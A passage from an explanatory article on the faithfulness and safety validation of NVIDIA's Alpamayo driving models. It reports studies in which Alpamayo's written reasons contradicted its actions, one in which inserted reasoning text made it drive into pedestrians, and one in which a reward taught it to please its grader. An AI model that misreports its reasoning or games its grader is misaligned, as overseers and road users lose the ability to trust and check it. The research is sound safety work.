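Each of the five links scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if not, and the explanation's total score is their product, so one inconsistent link makes the total 0. A perfectly faithful model would always score 1, but a model could also score 1 by planning from the image and writing a fitting explanation. In training, the critic gives each link a probability instead of a 1 or 0, so the model receives some credit for each improvement.

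The team used Pinocchio to train its own planner, not Alpamayo. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the planner's outputs were consistent on all five links, compared with 43.4% when the team rewarded only trajectory accuracy. Rewarding similarity to expert reasoning, much as Alpamayo's training does, gave 57.5%. Training with Pinocchio led to a slightly higher trajectory error, 4.32 meters against 4.17 with the accuracy reward alone. Google's Gemini both scored the consistency and generated the labels for training Pinocchio, so the test probably favors Pinocchio somewhat. In a check on 100 explanations, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link.

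Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model both recognized the hazard in its text and responded to it for that reason. The Pinocchio-trained planner did so in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. The low scores are more informative than the difference between them, although none of the models had trained on AI-edited images. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down.

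### How often the reasons are wrong

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) hand-labeled 150 pairs of written reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. It counted a reason as reliable if the camera images supported it, the proposed maneuver was safe, and the maneuver followed from the stated causes. Fifty of the 150 reasons were unreliable, and 43 of those included claims that the images did not support. In one case, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the vehicle was in the next lane.

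The reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, even though an explanation is most useful when the car changes what it is doing.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). Yu and colleagues base a run-time monitor on this plausible link between mismatch and danger, but the sample includes only nine unsafe trajectories, and difficult scenes might cause both problems.

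These rates do not describe typical driving, because the researchers chose scenes to cover many road types and conditions and then favored drives with kinds of decisions they had not yet seen. One person labeled most of the pairs alone. A second person independently labeled ten pairs, and the two agreed about reliability on nine of them.

Alpamayo 1.5 also does poorly when researchers ask it directly about causes. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), it answered 36.9% of 7,285 questions correctly, and two AI judges gave its explanations an average of 0.71 out of 2. ORION, another driving VLA, answered 57.3% correctly but scored 0.19 for its explanations, so a model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily explain its answers better. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414 and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.433, both below the general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502.

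### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo 1's text and trajectory tend to change together. When noise, fog or different lighting changed the written reason, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far from the original as when the reason stayed the same (21.8 against 4.1 meters). Under the paper's formula, these distances combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path, so the typical shift per point is one-eighth as large, about 2.7 and 0.5 meters.

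The researchers describe this link as correlational, since the damaged image could change both outputs separately. The link may also have a technical cause, because even with a fixed random seed, a reason of a different length could use more or fewer random numbers and so change the action expert's starting noise. There are also exceptions to the link. Darkening the images altered 39% of the reasons but increased the error against the human path by only 5 centimeters. When the images were poor, the model gave no warning and wrote in the same confident tone that the lane ahead was clear.

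The best evidence that the reasoning affects the action comes from *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The Uber AV Labs team replaced the text Alpamayo 1.5 had written and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. As a control, they removed the model's own text and put it back, which changed nothing.

On an empty simulated road, text about braking for a car shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 meters. Text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 meters, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car while the model drove, it covered 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds. On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because it hallucinated obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. It finished none of its four attempts, but finished all four when the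 researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate.

They then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The model always stopped without this text, but with it the model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The inserted text can therefore override what the cameras show, but not when the obstacle is visually obvious.

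The effects on the planned path were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received. That is reasonable, but Alpamayo 1.5 also had a better backbone and more training data. The tests used CARLA, a simulator whose artificial images are unlike the real video that Alpamayo trained on. The model probably relies less on its camera input there, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper bound. They expect the effects to go in the same direction with real video.

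The same study shows that agreement between a model's text and its actions can be misleading. ORION's text and actions agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car. But scrambling the words of an ORION explanation barely changed its effect on the path, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, so ORION was not responding to the meaning. Much of Alpamayo's disagreement came from timing, because it braked early and kept writing that it should slow down when it was already barely moving. Some of the mismatches counted in other studies may be equally harmless.

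The more the written reasoning influences the car's actions, the more easily an error in the text can make the car stop for an invented obstacle or hit an overlooked pedestrian. Reducing that influence better protects the driving from such errors, but makes the text a less faithful explanation of why the car acted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the trajectory decoder, or limiting how far the text can affect safety-critical decisions.

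## How does the group propose to make such a model safe in a car?

When NVIDIA launched its safety system Halos in March 2025, Pavone said that AI systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Kani quoted him in *NVIDIA Launches NVIDIA Halos, a Full-Stack, Comprehensive Safety System for Autonomous Vehicles*. Halos is a company-wide system, and Pavone's group is only one of the contributors.

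### Why a single network is hard to verify

In compositional verification, engineers write a requirement for each part of a system, test the parts separately, and show that the car is safe if every part meets its requirement. Suppose a car traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must stop for a pedestrian. The perception part has to detect her at 40 meters, the planner has to react within half a second, and the brakes have to slow the car by 6 m/s². The car covers 7.5 meters before it brakes and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 meters while braking. It stops after about 26 meters, so the requirements are sufficient. If a supplier later changes the brakes, engineers can test the new brakes without repeating the perception tests.

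An engineer can't check whether an end-to-end network detected a pedestrian at 40 meters, because the numbers inside the network have no agreed meaning. If the network plans a bad path, the engineer can't tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected her but planned badly. Retraining the network to fix one mistake can also change its behavior elsewhere, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

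In its August fact sheet, NVIDIA proposes using Alpamayo's written reasoning to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or action. This would restore some of the ability to trace failures that the modular design offered, but only if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually chose its action. Existing tests only partly support that.

Pavone was already concerned about the reliability of learned components before Alpamayo. In *Open Research Challenges in Vehicle Autonomy* (2022), a talk at the reinsurer Swiss Re, he described learned models as central to modern driving software but warned that they can be "unreliable and erratic". For example, a network trained mostly on daytime images may misread a scene at night, and the car may then act on the mistake. He called run-time monitors key to trustworthy machine learning. These monitors estimate how uncertain a network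 is about its current input and pass the estimate to the decision-making software. He also predicted that closed-loop simulation would play a growing role in validating cars.

### Guardrails at design, validation and deployment

Halos applies guardrails when developers design a system, when they validate it, and when it drives.

During design, developers can filter undesirable behavior and biases out of the training data. This matters for imitation learning because a model trained on many drivers who roll through stop signs may learn to do the same. During validation, developers run the system through simulated drives and check the results against safety requirements.

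Rule-based functions run in the car beside the learned model. NVIDIA describes them as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and lists automatic emergency braking among them. A simple rule might brake the car when a collision is less than two seconds away. If the vehicle ahead is 15 meters away and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, only 1.5 seconds remain, so the car brakes whatever path the network has planned. Engineers can verify this rule in the traditional way, which restores compositional verification for a small part of the system, although the network still does most of the driving.

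The rule still depends on a distance and a speed from perception software, which can miss an object. Emergency braking also can't correct every bad decision. It may prevent a crash at an intersection, but it can't determine whether the car should have yielded earlier.

Some of the other functions NVIDIA lists, such as lane departure warning, need a driver to respond. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure, but a Level 4 system has to keep operating until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. A robotaxi therefore needs a fallback that can drive. Halos combines modular components with end-to-end models, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks". The checks need to be independent because one that relied on Alpamayo's reading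 of the scene could miss a pedestrian that Alpamayo had missed.

### How many miles are enough?

The most direct way to show that a car is safe is to drive it and count the deaths, but deaths are so rare that this requires driving an enormous distance. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study of this problem, *Driving to Safety* by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016). The study's benchmark is the death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

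Let λ be the death rate per mile and *n* the number of miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is:

- P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, *n* must be large enough to make this chance 5%:

- n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The result would also apply only to the software the fleet was running, which developers usually want to update long before twelve years have passed.

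By the rule of three, engineers need about 3*N* hours without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in *N* hours. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. The table applies the rule to illustrative targets from Topan and colleagues. "L2++" is an industry term for advanced Level 2 systems, which a human still supervises.

| Failure to rule out | Level | Target: at most one in | Failure-free hours needed |
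|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for nothing at high speed | L2 | 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Serious conflict at an unprotected intersection | L2++ | 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
| Camera error about an obstacle that matters for a lane change | L4 | 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Death | General | 10–100 million hours | 30–300 million |

The target death rate is about a tenth of the human rate, to allow for impaired drivers and other uncertainties. Topan and colleagues note that the right target is open to debate.

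Narrower requirements make the work manageable. For the intersection target, developers can pick out the intersections from 60,000 hours of recordings and simulate only those. But meeting every requirement on a list shows that the car is safe only if the list covers the ways it could cause serious harm. The developers have to argue this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument is also compositional, but it divides the problem by hazard instead of by software part, so it can work for a network that developers can't divide into parts. The camera requirement is an exception, because a network that outputs only a path has no list of obstacles to check for errors.

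### When simulated miles count

In a reconstructed drive, developers can change the car's approach speed, shift the timing of crossing traffic, or add a parked vehicle that blocks the view. They can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times without putting anyone at risk.

For these miles to support a safety claim, the simulator has to be realistic in the respects that matter for that claim. Topan and colleagues test this by rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two outcomes measures the simulator's error. The realism needed depends on the question. To check whether a car brakes unnecessarily, developers can replay recorded sensor data in an open-loop test, because the false alarm itself is the failure. To check whether it collides in an intersection, they need a closed-loop test with realistic camera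 images and traffic that reacts to the car.

The sample also has to match how customers drive, because thousands of hours on highways give little evidence about city intersections. Developers have to account for errors in their automatic labels and scoring tools, and people review the failures that the software flags.

The formula above assumes independent evidence, which altered versions of the same scene don't provide. A thousand variations of one recording share the same street and often the same simulator errors, so they provide much less information than a thousand separate drives. Topan and colleagues use real recordings to keep the statistics tied to actual driving, and altered ones to cover situations that are foreseeable but too rare to record.

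In the best case, the group's Sim2Val method cuts the variance of an estimate to 17% of what it was, so a developer could reach the same precision with about a sixth as many real miles. This reduction depends on how closely simulated results track real ones, which is hardest to establish for fatal crashes because there are so few real ones to compare.

Topan and colleagues also look at where failures are concentrated, because a good average isn't enough. They borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. After launch, developers keep comparing the failure rate in customers' cars with the predictions. This can expose a wrong assumption, but only after the public has started to bear the risk.

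The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has reviewed NVIDIA's Level 4 system against three safety standards. The review covered safety management planning and the testing strategy, so it supports the process but doesn't show that a car meets the targets. NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab, accredited by the American body ANAB, which checks whether partners have integrated their products safely with Halos. NVIDIA sells the technology that these partners use, so its lab can't replace an outside assessment of Halos itself.

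### Fitting the model into the car

A car needs each plan in time to act on it. NVIDIA measured Alpamayo 1's 99-millisecond response time on an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, according to *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On a smaller desktop machine, Jeon and colleagues found that preparing the input alone took about 250 milliseconds. They cut the total time by up to 69% by sharing one written reason among several trajectories and removing unnecessary steps from the action expert's code.

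The larger models must be compressed to fit in the memory of a car's computer. Alpamayo 2 Super used about 76 gigabytes in NVIDIA's seven-camera test, while Thor, NVIDIA's current computer for cars, has 64.

Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run in a car. Its backbone has about 2.45 billion parameters and its action expert about 0.2 billion, according to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. It takes 22 images from six cameras, with more frames from the two front cameras, and was trained on reasoning labels generated by Alpamayo 2 Super. In the November post by Pavone and Ivanovic, NVIDIA reports that going from camera image to trajectory takes 160–190 milliseconds on Thor. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 5 to 6 meters in that time. To get the processing time this low, developers store the model's numbers at lower precision and use a small draft model, which proposes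 several words at once for the main model to check.

The model also saves time by reasoning only when needed. In routine driving, it can output a special marker instead of a written reason. It still processes the images and plans a trajectory, as 雷峰网 explains. The model learns from its training when a scene is risky, and the published design has no separate detector for this.

A monitor that compares the model's stated reason with its trajectory, like the one Yu and colleagues proposed, cannot check a step that has no written reasoning. The marker shows only that the model treated the scene as routine, and that judgment may be wrong. If the model misses a pedestrian, it may take the road to be empty and skip the reasoning when an auditor would most want to read it. The independent checks then have to catch the error without the text.

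### Training on consequences and grading the reasons

Alpamayo 2 Edge also went through reinforcement learning in AlpaGym, where a small steering error can grow into a larger one and lower the model's reward. NVIDIA supplies a learned traffic model, so the other vehicles can react to how Alpamayo 2 Edge drives, unlike those in the first Alpamayo paper's simulations. Training in simulation addresses the weakness Pavone sees in training on recordings alone.

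This training improved closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version of the model without it. However, both the training and the test used NVIDIA's simulation tools, and a model can learn behavior that works only in its simulator. Measuring how much of the gain carries over to real driving would require road tests.

In AlpaSim, the finished model drove an average of 15.15 kilometers between at-fault collisions or departures from the road, 雷峰网 reports. If the 48.9% refers to this measure, the model averaged about 10 kilometers before training in AlpaGym. The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super scored only 1.50 in August, so the two tests probably count incidents differently. The new test covered 875 scenes, each driven three times. If each scene lasted about 20 seconds, the usual length in NVIDIA's public collection, the test included roughly 15 hours of driving. That is enough to compare models,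 but testing whether a model meets the target for deaths requires at least 30 million hours.

To improve the written reasons, the team developed AlpaJudge, a model that grades them and was calibrated on human judgments. One version compares a reason with an expert's reference text and never sees the images. The other needs no reference. It receives images from the front cameras and a summary of the car's past and future maneuvers, and scores five things:

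- whether the reason matches what the car did
- whether the action is safe
- whether the images support the reason
- whether the reason includes the important factors
- whether the causes and the action fit together

The two scores about the action make up 60% of the total. This version needs the car's future maneuvers as input, so it can grade training data and finished drives but can't act as a monitor in a moving car.

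In an experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super, training with AlpaJudge as the reward raised the automatic score by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. A baseline reward raised the automatic score more, by 13.4%, but raised human ratings by only 1.8%. The baseline had mostly taught the model to satisfy the grader. AlpaJudge seems to reduce this problem, but like the earlier rewards, it doesn't test faithfulness.

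### Is Alpamayo on the road?

Alpamayo 1 has driven a real car in urban road tests, according to NVIDIA. The company's August fact sheet describes the Alpamayo models published by then as cloud models and lists Mercedes-Benz as a partner for NVIDIA's DRIVE hardware, not for Alpamayo. This contradicts Machine Herald's *NVIDIA Alpamayo Enters Production* (2026), an AI-written article from March, which claimed that the model was shipping in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The CLA's driver-assistance system is Level 2, so a human still supervises it.

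In October 2026, Volvo Cars extended its partnership with NVIDIA to develop automated driving for its next generation of cars, as Vimal reported in *Volvo Cars extends Nvidia automated driving partnership* (2026). The system will combine NVIDIA's Hyperion vehicle architecture, the Halos operating system and software called the Alpamayo Stack, according to Automotive Business' *Volvo Cars usará tecnologia da NVIDIA em próximos veículos* (2026).

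Volvo wants the cars to handle highways, city traffic and parking, and it wants to introduce "eyes-off" and "mind-off" driving gradually, according to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026). Eyes-off usually means that the driver may look away but must take over when asked, and mind-off that the driver no longer has to be ready to take over. A gradual introduction would let Volvo collect evidence while drivers can still intervene. But a supervised car may avoid some crashes only because its driver intervened, so Volvo would need to count those interventions before using the car's safety record to argue that it can drive alone.
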